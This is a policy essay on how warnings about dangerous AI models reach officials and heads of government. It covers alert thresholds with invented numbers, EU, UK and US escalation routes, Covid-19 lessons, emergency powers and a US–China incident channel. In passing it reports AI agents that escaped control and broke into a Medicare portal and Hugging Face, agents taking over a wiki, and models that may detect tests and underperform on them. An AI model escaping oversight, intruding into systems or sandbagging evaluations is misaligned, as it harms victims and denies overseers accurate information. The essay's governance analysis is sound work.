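Even the third criterion does not cover findings. Gomez and colleagues note that a developer's tests may reveal a danger before release, but they think the question of escalation arises when someone observes the danger in real use. A dangerous result in a supervised test isn't even a near miss, because nobody came close to harm, so an assessor using the eight criteria would have nothing to assess.

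The comparison by Gomez and colleagues omits SB 53's requirement that developers report some findings to the government. Large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Because these summaries follow a schedule, an alarming result found the day after one is sent could wait three months for the next.

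Developers' own capability thresholds could determine which findings are escalated. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A government could require a company to report within a day whenever a model crosses such a threshold. The company already runs the tests and learns the result first, so the rule would take little extra work to introduce.

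However, the thresholds were not written for this purpose. Jackson and colleagues find that they are mostly qualitative, and that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon are too vague to enforce consistently. The thresholds can also be high. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's definition of a catastrophic risk starts at no more than a hundredth of that dollar amount. And if crossing a threshold gets officials involved, a company has a reason to raise it, word it loosely or delay the test.

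Someone other than the developer would therefore have to check. Under SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but the developer writes that framework. The AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand documents from a developer and, if they are inadequate, evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, some of which concerned independent evaluations. A government could set a common minimum threshold, let a company use its own if it was stricter, and have a testing institute repeat a sample of the tests.

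Crossing a threshold still wouldn't show how likely an attack was, because that also depends on the attackers and their targets. The result might therefore justify telling an official but not calling in a prime minister, and a rule for alerts should distinguish between these cases.

### How sure is sure enough?

An expert who is considering an alert can make two mistakes. Sending one about a harmless model is a false alarm, which costs F. Staying silent about a dangerous model is a miss, which costs M. If p is the probability that the danger is real, silence has an expected cost of p × M, and an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The expert should send the alert when silence would cost more:

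p × M > (1 − p) × F

Rearranging this gives a threshold for p:

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real danger is as bad as raising a false alarm, an expert should send an alert only when the danger is more likely than not. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the expert should send one once the probability of danger exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. An expert can therefore be right to send an alert about a danger that probably isn't real.

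M should include only the harm that a warning could prevent. If nobody can act in time, M is zero. M also depends on the recipient, because a warning is worth more to an agency with the power to act on it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2% of new models have a certain dangerous capability. A test detects it in 90% of the models that have it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of those that don't.

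Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones. That makes 67 positive results, of which 18 are correct, so a model that tests positive has a 27% chance of being dangerous. Many people would guess closer to 90%, because they overlook how many of the models are harmless.

Suppose a second test has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first. Testers run it on the 67 flagged models. It flags about 16 of the 18 dangerous ones and two or three of the 49 harmless ones, so a model that both tests flag has an 87% chance of being dangerous.

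The right response to a finding depends on how much harm a false alarm would do (F) compared with a missed warning (M). Telling a few officials does little harm if the finding is wrong, so suppose that F:M is 1:20. They should then be told if the finding is at least about 5% likely to be right. Bringing national leaders together does more harm, since it disrupts their work, may leak and could frighten the public. If F:M is 1:2 in that case, the threshold rises to 33%.

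| Evidence | Probability of danger | Tell officials (above 4.8%)? | Convene leaders (above 33%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 2% | No | No |
| One positive result | 27% | Yes | No |
| Two independent positive results | 87% | Yes | Yes |
| One positive, then one negative | 3.7% | No, stand down | No |

This is the case for graded levels of alert. With a single level, the experts would have to choose between calling leaders together at 27%, which is too early given these costs, and telling nobody until the second test result arrived. The WHO's committee faced a similar choice in January 2020. With two levels, officials can use the days between the tests to find out who uses the model and what they could do about it.

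The last row shows that if the second test is negative, the probability falls below the lower threshold and the officials can stand down. Each level should therefore have a rule for ending an alert, or officials will be left with old warnings that nobody has withdrawn.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. An expert who thought that 10% of new models had the capability would put the chance that this model has it at 67% after one positive result, and would want to convene the leaders at once. Nobody knows the true figure for a new kind of model, so two careful experts could agree entirely about the test and still disagree about whether to issue an alert. They are less likely to misunderstand each other if each states the starting figure they used.

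Officials also don't need exact values for F and M. At a probability of 27%, an alert is worth sending if a miss would be more than about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. A minister may be able to judge that without putting a number on either mistake.

### When a second test adds little

The jump from 27% to 87% depends on the two tests being independent, and AI tests seldom are. Two teams may use similar tasks, the same scoring software or the same assumptions about what counts as success. Jackson and colleagues similarly object that most risk models treat their inputs as independent with little justification.

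If a shared flaw causes the second test to wrongly flag half of the harmless models that the first test wrongly flagged, a second positive result raises the probability that a model is dangerous to only 40%. If the second test wrongly flags two-thirds of them, the probability is just below the 33% needed to convene leaders. If the second test is a rerun that always repeats the first test's mistakes, it does not help distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

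Tests that share a weakness can also miss a real danger. A model that detects one test and underperforms on it may do the same on the next, so two negative results may reassure officials more than they should.

A second test is more useful if it would go wrong for different reasons than the first. After a high score on written biology questions, for example, a supervised laboratory study with novices would add much more than another set of questions, but it would also take longer. If the developer plans to release the model on Friday, the experts may have to send the higher alert without the study's results, or ask for a short delay.

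### False alarms and tired officials

In the example, 49 of the first 67 alerts are false, or almost three out of four. The rule allows this because each false alarm does little harm. But officials who have read several false alarms may stop paying attention, and the rule doesn't account for that unless someone adjusts M. If officials act on only half of the alerts, each alert prevents half as much harm on average, and the lower threshold rises from 4.8% to 9.1%. If they act on one in ten, it rises to 33%, and a single positive result is no longer worth reporting.

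Testers can help by reducing false positives. If the false-positive rate fell from 5% to 1%, a model that tested positive would have a 65% chance of being dangerous, up from 27%. Detecting every dangerous model, instead of 90% of them, would raise that chance from 27% to only 29%. The best AI tests may already produce few false positives, because a model can't easily fake success at a difficult task. It would still be wrong to accept more missed dangerous models in exchange for fewer false positives without considering the harm those models could do.

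The sender should also tell recipients how often to expect false alarms. An official who has been told that three out of four early alerts will come to nothing has less reason to lose trust after three false alarms. The sender could keep a public count of alerts, withdrawals and known misses, leaving out sensitive details. Over time, that record would provide real numbers to replace some of the invented ones.

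### Pressure to stay silent

An expert deciding whether to send an alert faces different consequences from the public. Colleagues and reporters will know whom to blame for a false alarm, but if the expert says nothing and harm follows, few people may ever learn that a warning was possible. If a false alarm seems as bad to the expert as a missed warning, the expert's own threshold for sending an alert is 50%. The expert would then stay silent at 27%, even though the government wanted to hear about anything above 4.8%.

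Companies have similar incentives. Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be mandatory because developers see most dangers first and have the least reason to report them. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose the wiki episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers found it. This shows that a company's silence is poor evidence that nothing has happened, though it doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI suppressed a warning. OpenAI has since published a framework for reporting such behaviour faster.

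Some rules already reduce the pressure. Under the Commission's reporting template, filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. The AI Office also has an online tool that lets people who work with developers report a violation and answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Nobody has to have been hurt, so an employee can report a danger that the company itself would have no duty to report. But the protection covers only employees whose job includes dealing with the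 risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, and outside testers may have no protection.

Another remedy would be to require a named person to write down the reason whenever a result crossed an agreed threshold and the experts decided against an alert. Deciding against an alert would then no longer be the safest choice for that person's career, though it might still be the correct one.

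### Should one expert be able to send an alert?

Suppose that 20 experts assess a harmless model and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly finding it dangerous. If they make their mistakes independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will find it dangerous. If any one of them could convene national leaders, most harmless models would lead to a meeting. Requiring three experts to agree would cut the chance to about 8%. In practice the experts would read the same results and make some of the same mistakes, so the chance of at least one false alarm would be lower than 64%, and agreement among three would be weaker evidence of danger than if their mistakes were independent.

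A majority vote has the opposite problem, since it can overrule the only member who has seen a particular log or who understands a particular virus. The other 19 may be judging something outside their field. The method of combining estimates can also determine whether the panel alerts officials. For the divided panel imagined in the section on design choices, the average estimate of nearly 6% would be enough to tell officials, but the median of 1% would not. A panel should choose its method before it sees the estimates.

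Graded alert levels could make use of dissent without giving one person control of the whole system. A single expert could send the lowest-level alert, with the evidence attached, and colleagues would have a day or so to add their views but could not stop it. A higher-level alert would need either several experts from different institutions or a second kind of evidence. The rules would protect an expert who was honestly mistaken, but someone who kept sending weak alerts could lose the right to send them alone.

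An anonymous warning could start an urgent check instead of an alert, because the recipient can't judge the sender's expertise or motives. The people who check the warning should not work for the company it concerns.

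## From an expert warning to a head of government

European Union law sets out part of the route that an expert alert takes to someone who can act on it. In Britain and the United States, government testers are closer to the newest models, but most of the steps between them and the head of government depend on habit.

### The EU's qualified alert

The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, separate from the UN's, to advise the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission says the panel has 60 members, most of them academics. One is Yoshua Bengio, who also has a leading role in both international assessments.

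The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, according to the legal text reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that a model meets those conditions if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

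The first ground is the useful one for urgent findings. It doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, and "reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof. An alert can therefore be based on a worrying test result, which the Act's duty to report serious incidents mostly doesn't cover.

*Article 90* requires an alert to include a contact at the developer, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, and anything else the panel thinks relevant. It doesn't require a statement of how confident the experts are or how much time is left, though the panel could add both.

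The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. Any member can start preparing an alert without waiting for a request.

2. At least a simple majority of the members must vote to issue it. With 60 members, that means 31.

3. The panel sends it through a secure interface, where it can later correct or withdraw it.

4. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide what to do.

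5. If the AI Office wants to act, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then demand information, evaluate the model, or ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. If it doesn't want to act, it closes the alert.

According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, an alert also lets the AI Office evaluate a model without first finding the developer's documents inadequate.

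An alert needs a majority of all members, so 30 who are travelling or undecided can block it as effectively as 30 who oppose it. The panel may write voting rules that include a "silence procedure", under which a proposal normally passes unless somebody objects in time. This would help when many members are away, as they may be in August.

Evidence is also hard to get. If the panel needs a developer's documents, a third of its members must support the request, and the AI Office can take two weeks to decide whether to pass it on. Only the expert leading the task and up to two colleagues may then see the documents. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 would have to come from members who hadn't seen them.

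The AI Office can also take longer than two weeks, because the limit runs from the day the alert counts as complete. If the office asks for more information on day 13 and the panel needs a week to supply it, the alert is complete on day 20 and the office has until day 34. A company planning to release a model on Friday would have done so long before then.

The regulation requires the AI Office to give the panel its reasons when it refuses a request for documents, and to report regularly to the Board on the requests it receives. The office has no such duties when it closes an alert. If a majority of the panel warned of a serious danger and the office disagreed, it would not have to tell any government.

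The written procedure has no step for passing an alert to a head of government. Members of the Board could tell their own governments, and the Commission's president could tell the national leaders in the European Council, but they are not required to. Confidentiality rules also bar experts from privately sharing a developer's secrets with a prime minister.

The regulation's stated reason for requiring a majority is that an alert could do a lot of damage to a company. That requirement makes sense for a procedure that may end in enforcement, but much less sense for a preliminary warning meant to get a few officials to start preparing.

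### No public sign of an alert

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission expected to rely on alerts to monitor models from August 2025 until its full powers began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so nobody could have sent an alert during the first ten months of that period.

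The panel doesn't seem to have sent an alert since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, describes the panel's work up to then without mentioning one. This isn't proof, since an alert could be confidential. But an unannounced alert is unlikely, because the panel had only just met in person for the first time and was still deciding the scope of its initial work.

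The experts have reached a senior politician by another route. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, attended a special meeting the panel held on models that had escaped control. The panel then contributed to questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

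This exchange happened because a politician wanted to hear from the experts, and it needed no vote. It came 85 days after Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, were similarly to brief EU leaders at their first summit on AI, in Dublin, according to Foo in *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit*. Mensch has a commercial interest in what leaders conclude. An invitation also gives an expert no right to return a month later with bad news.

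Warnings may have one informal shortcut to the AI Office. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist on the panel, has also become Lead Scientific Adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. He could presumably tell the office about a colleague's worry before the panel votes. The office would still need staff to investigate it, and The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counted 36 people in the enforcement unit when its powers began.

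Even if an alert from the panel reaches the AI Office, the office might not be able to act on it. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules while a company was testing a model, but would if the model got out and affected the EU market. On that reading, if the panel warned about a dangerous model that its developer used only internally, the AI Office would have to wait until the model got out before acting.

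### The British route

The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A worrying result would normally go from the testers to the institute's director, then to senior officials in the department, then to the technology secretary, who can raise it with the prime minister. The route was shorter in 2023, when the chair of the taskforce that became the institute reported directly to the prime minister as well as to the technology secretary.

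A second route is through the government's chief scientific adviser, who runs the Government Office for Science and advises the prime minister and the cabinet directly. If the institute's director and the adviser talk often, a finding could reach Downing Street in an afternoon without passing through the department's hierarchy.

In an emergency the government convenes COBR, a committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where it meets. The prime minister or another senior minister chairs it. COBR can call on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a temporary group of experts that the chief scientific adviser normally leads. Published guidance covers much of this, including the practice of having one department lead the response.

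The guidance covers emergencies that somebody has already recognised. No public document appears to specify which test results the institute must send to ministers, or how soon. It could also be hard to tell which department should lead. A model that helps people break into hospital networks might be the responsibility of the health department, the Home Office, the cyber security agency or the institute's own department, and each could reasonably assume that another was handling it.

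### The American route

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is further from the head of government, because its parent agency, NIST, is part of the Commerce Department. Under the ordinary chain of command, a finding goes from the center's head to NIST's director, then to the commerce secretary, then to the White House staff, who decide what the president sees.

One step in this chain was once set out in a national security memorandum, which President Biden signed in October 2024. It required the center's predecessor to report its findings to the president at least once a year, through the national security adviser. The requirement covered only this routine report, and it isn't clear that anyone still follows it, since President Trump ordered a review of Biden's AI policies three months later.

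On 4 October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Other members come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

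This could shorten the route considerably. Clayton is already the president's main intelligence adviser, so if a tester convinced him, he could take the warning directly to the president. But none of the members named in these reports comes from the Commerce Department, where the testers work. Trump's list of groups the task force will consult includes consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, but not scientists.

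The task force may also be unreceptive to some warnings. Trump asked it to make sure America keeps its lead, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). A finding that an American company should delay its best model would conflict with that aim. Clayton might pass it on anyway, since an intelligence chief's job includes delivering unwelcome news.

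The task force could soon make the route clearer. It has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027, and is expected to examine how the government learns of AI breaches and other incidents. Because that review would focus on incidents, it may again leave out test findings.

### How many people can stop a message

| | What is written down | Who can stop the message | Can experts reach the leader directly? |
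|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Grounds, contents, vote and a two-week decision, but nothing beyond the AI Office and the Board | 30 of the panel's 60 members, by not voting for it; then the AI Office | Only by invitation |
| UK | How COBR and SAGE work, but no public rule for test findings | The institute's director, the department's officials, the technology secretary, the prime minister's staff | The chief scientific adviser can; the institute has no formal right |
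| US | The task force reports to the president and chief of staff, but no public rule covers test findings | The center's head, NIST's director, the commerce secretary, White House staff | Clayton can; the testers have no formal right |

Suppose four people in a chain each pass on a sound warning 90% of the time, deciding independently. The warning would get through about 66% of the time. A second, independent chain of the same length would raise that to 88%. These numbers are invented, and the real gain would be smaller because people in both chains would have the same doubts. The example is still a good argument for letting the chief scientific adviser, or someone like Clayton, hear from testers directly.

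The people in the chain also stop weak warnings, and they know things the testers may not, such as whether the hospitals have already repaired the flaw. A second route also lets more false alarms through. This matters less if officials can add a note to a warning they disagree with but can't hold it back.

### Two intrusions by date

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a government portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

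Those 84 days include two delays. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover what its agent had done, depending on when in August it found out, and the news then took between 10 and 40 days to reach the government. A legal deadline that starts when the company finds out could shorten only the second delay, and might not shorten even that. The government heard on 10 September, so if OpenAI learned of the intrusion on 31 August, the news arrived within the 15 days that several reporting rules allow.

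The intrusion into Hugging Face went faster.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 18 June | 11–13 July |
| Developer learns its agents were involved | August | 20 July |
| Affected organisation knows | 10 September at the latest | 16 July at the latest |
| Time from the start of the intrusion | Up to 84 days | Up to 5 days |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. A government that relied only on developers' reports would have learned of it at least four days later. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and a technology company is probably better at spotting intruders than most public bodies. Still, the cases suggest that monitoring agents as they run and telling victims whom to call would save more time than a tighter deadline for filing reports.

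The Commission did not visibly respond when OpenAI and Anthropic gave it advance notice about their models' break-ins. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that a European association of small technology firms complained at the end of July that "Europe's response to it has been silence". The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers. It asked detailed questions about the incidents on 6 November, 109 days after OpenAI had identified its agents.

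A notice to a government also might not reach its leader. It may go to a cyber security agency or to the department that runs the website, where an official has to realise that a minor breach by an AI agent might matter more than a similar breach by a teenager.

### What happened to scientific advice in Britain in 2020

In 2020, Britain's scientists had a better route to the prime minister than AI experts in any country now have to their head of government. The chief scientific adviser and the chief medical officer could speak to Boris Johnson in person, and the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) was meeting by late January. Britain still responded slowly to the pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, explained why in reports published in 2024 and 2025.

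| 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 January | COBR holds its first meeting on the virus, with the health secretary in the chair |
| 2 March | Johnson chairs COBR on the virus for the first time |
| 14–15 March | Advisers in Downing Street press him to change course |
| 16 March | The government asks people to avoid unnecessary contact |
| 23 March | Johnson announces a lockdown |
| 21 September | SAGE advises considering a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown |
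| 5 November | A second national lockdown begins in England |

Thirty-eight days passed before the prime minister took the chair. The Inquiry found that Johnson should have realised sooner that the emergency needed his leadership. It attributed his slowness partly to his optimism and other demands on his attention. It also cited the health department's misleading assurances that the country was well prepared, which reached him with the warning and made it seem less urgent.

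The way ministers asked for advice also weakened it. The Inquiry praised SAGE for producing good science quickly, but found that the government hadn't clearly stated its objectives. Scientists could estimate how many people would need a hospital bed under each policy, but ministers had to decide how to weigh deaths against closed schools and lost jobs. A warning about AI would have the same problem if the leader who received it had never considered what level of risk would justify delaying a product.

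Some of the advice was poor. One argument for waiting was that people would tire of restrictions imposed too early, but the Inquiry concluded that this idea of "behavioural fatigue" had no basis in behavioural science. Closer questioning might have exposed this. The Inquiry's 2024 report, which covered the years before the pandemic, found that ministers had seen too narrow a range of scientific opinion and hadn't questioned it enough. It also found that advisers lacked the freedom to dissent, and it recommended bringing in outsiders to argue against the official view.

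In March 2020 the challenge came late and somewhat by accident. No procedure required anyone to compare the forecasts with the number of hospital beds. A few officials and political advisers, including a data scientist who had been attending SAGE, did so and concluded that the existing plan would fail. They confronted Johnson roughly seven weeks after COBR's first meeting.

The final week mattered a great deal because infections were growing so quickly. The Inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown on 16 March, a week earlier, led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. That figure depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved, and Johnson didn't have it at the time. Even if the true number were half as large, the week's delay would have led to about 11,500 more deaths.

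Johnson's delay in the autumn is harder to excuse. By then he was familiar with the virus and the scientists and knew the consequences of waiting, yet 45 days passed between SAGE's advice and the second lockdown. The Inquiry criticised him for repeatedly changing his mind. A faster channel would not have helped, because he already had the advice and had reasons to resist it, including the harm that another lockdown would do.

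A leader could be slower to act on AI than on a pandemic, because there would be no daily count of patients with which to settle arguments, and doubts could last longer. But asking one company to postpone a release is far less disruptive than closing a country, and a leader could reverse it a week later, so the decision could also come faster.

### Do officials act on research they hear about?

A randomised trial involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities gives some evidence that informing politicians changes what they do. Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini published the results in 2021 as *How Research Affects Policy*.

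One experiment measured how much mayors and other local officials would pay to learn the results of evaluations of public programmes. The officials were willing to pay, preferred studies with larger samples, and changed their beliefs when they heard the findings.

In the other experiment, the researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a session about sending taxpayers letters to remind them to pay, a simple policy that earlier studies had found to work. More than a year later, the researchers checked which municipalities were using the letters. Informing a mayor had raised the probability that the municipality used them by about 10 percentage points, from a base of roughly a third.

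This is good evidence that politicians don't simply ignore research, but the effect was modest. More than half of the informed mayors still didn't adopt a policy that was cheap, well tested and likely to bring in money.

The trial with the mayors shows very little about emergencies. The mayors had months to decide, no powerful company was lobbying against reminder letters, and a mistake would have cost only some postage. A leader warned about an AI model would have days, weaker evidence and a much more expensive decision. The trial doesn't show whether such a leader would be more likely to act than the mayors were, because of the urgency, or less likely, because of the uncertainty. Its most relevant result is perhaps that the mayors preferred larger studies, which suggests that an alert should include the strength of its evidence as well as its conclusion.

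### Four remedies

Several governments and researchers have proposed ways to prepare for an urgent warning, such as naming its recipient in advance. Hungary has asked for a network of national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of a model, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary also wants a team of independent evaluators who already have security clearance, so that they don't have to be vetted during a crisis. Finland and Estonia have called for EU-level measures to respond to serious AI incidents.

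Warnings should go to a post rather than a named individual, and the post should have a deputy so that someone can receive them when the holder is away. Whoever is on duty also needs the right to interrupt the leader, because otherwise they are one more person who can stop the message.

Chatham House would address the same problem differently, by giving AI security institutes a formal role in crises and placing some of their staff close to the centre of political power. It warns that politicians would first have to settle the institutes' rivalries with other agencies. Developers might also be less willing to share their models with an institute that has more political influence.

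Chatham House recommends another remedy, emergency powers that take effect automatically. It suggests that governments could set up the triggers for these powers more easily by including AI in their national risk registers, the lists of dangers they plan for. It also recommends keeping draft agreements ready, and gives the example of a 2016 amendment to the ozone treaty that American officials had fully drafted years before enough countries supported it. A government could similarly draft a domestic order to delay a model's release and have lawyers check it before anyone needed it.

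Rehearsals would show whether these arrangements work. Chatham House recommends table-top exercises, in which officials talk through an invented crisis. They are cheap, and they can reveal that two departments each expect the other to lead. But governments don't always act on what they learn. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in 2016, and by June 2020 it had fully dealt with only 8 of the 22 lessons. The Covid-19 Inquiry therefore recommended that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six.

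The fourth remedy is a duty to reply, which is missing from both Chatham House's list and the EU's rules on alerts. American transport safety offers a model. When the National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation to the transportation secretary after an accident, the secretary must answer in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

An AI alert would need a much shorter deadline. The recipient might have to acknowledge it within a day and state within three days what the government will do and why, even if it plans to do nothing. A government that kept postponing a decision in the autumn of 2020 would have found this awkward, because it would have had to give a written reason each time. Some leaders would ask for warnings by telephone to avoid leaving a record, so the duty to respond should apply however the alert arrives.

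Of these remedies, a named recipient and a duty to reply are inexpensive and take no power away from anyone, so a government unsure how large the risk is could still adopt both. Automatic powers are much more controversial.

### Emergency powers and their misuse

A government with the power to shut down AI systems in an emergency could declare one as a pretext, for example to target a model that its critics rely on or a foreign company that competes with a favoured domestic one. The power to demand data quickly could expose what private users have typed into a chatbot. Few voters could judge whether the technical grounds for an emergency were real, particularly if the evidence was secret.

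Governments have stretched emergency powers before. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree without setting an end date. In June parliament repealed that law but also gave the government new powers to declare a health emergency.

Automatic triggers partly answer this objection, since a leader can't invoke the powers unless the agreed conditions have been met. But they give control of the powers to whoever controls the measurement, and a flawed test or a manipulated result could start an emergency that no elected person had chosen. Thresholds that developers wrote for themselves would be a strange basis for suspending normal law.

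Besides the courts and transparency rules that Chatham House recommends, the Covid-19 Inquiry called for time limits on emergency powers and regular reports to Parliament on their use. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 already has such rules. Emergency regulations under the Act lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. The government can use the Act when an event threatens serious damage, even before any damage happens.

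A cautious design would let a trigger start only measures a government can easily undo, such as a demand for records or a pause of a few days before a release. Anything longer would need a decision by the leader and then by parliament or a court. Some misuse would still be possible, since even a week's delay can hurt a company that is racing a competitor. Critics of emergency powers could reasonably ask for compensation when an alert turns out to be false, and having to pay would give the government a reason to check the evidence before extending the pause.

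## Warnings from one government to another

A head of government may be warned of a danger that threatens another country more than their own. An AI system that escapes from an American company could do damage in China, or the other way round. Companies in these two countries build most of the strongest models. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Two months later they hadn't publicly explained how it would work.

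### What a warning gives away

If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese electricity network, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion coming from American computers, and their leaders might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick warning from the American government could prevent retaliation and help the engineers stop the agents. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice, so one of them could misread a technical event as an attack.

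China would learn from the same message that the model exists, roughly what it can do, and that its developer lost control of it. The details most useful to the engineers, such as the flaw the agents exploited, would also help Chinese hackers. A warning that someone had stolen a model's weights could start a race to obtain them. The Los Angeles Times reported that the White House has already accused Chinese actors of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. American officials would therefore be reluctant to point out which model was most worth copying.

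China might also not believe the message, because a government that had attacked on purpose could claim it was an accident. In an invented example, Chinese officials initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect the United States to report 90% of accidents and to pretend that 30% of its attacks were accidents. A message would then lower the probability of an attack from 50% to 25%, while silence would raise it to 87.5%.

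Opening a channel therefore makes silence look more suspicious, even though a government may be silent only because it doesn't know what happened. After the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, the US government couldn't have admitted to something that OpenAI had not yet discovered.

### From Geneva to Washington

The Los Angeles Times reported that President Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed convinced in November 2023 that China and the United States needed an emergency channel for AI. They met President Biden's team in Woodside, California, and agreed to further talks, which took place in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally regarded any American proposal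 to limit a capability "as being a trap".

Biden and Xi reached one understanding, in Peru in November 2024. Its published wording affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newspaper describes this as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the wording leaves room for AI in the early-warning systems that inform the decision. The understanding also created no way of reporting an accident.

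Sullivan says that he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but that it didn't seem very interested. This changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Officials told the newspaper that the model had alarmed both governments and that they had quietly discussed an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". If so, the model gave China's government more reason to want a warning if such a system escaped, but also more reason to suspect that American talk of safety was meant to keep China behind.

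Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit in September, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The two governments announced their agreement when the summit ended on 25 September.

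### The White House and Chinese texts

Each government published its own account. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes the American one, and El Imparcial's *China y Estados Unidos Alcanzan Ocho Resultados y Entendimientos* (2026) gives the Chinese one in Spanish.

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
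| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "SI" instead of "AI" | No mention of "SI" |

The difference in names is probably harmless, since Trump uses "super intelligence" as another word for AI. But if American officials later decided that the term covered only the most capable models, the two sides might disagree about whether an incident involving an ordinary model should be reported through the channel.

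Neither government defined "incident". The channel they promised covers only incidents, so neither has agreed to tell the other about a dangerous test result. If an American company found that its unreleased model could design a pathogen, the US government could keep quiet without breaking the agreement.

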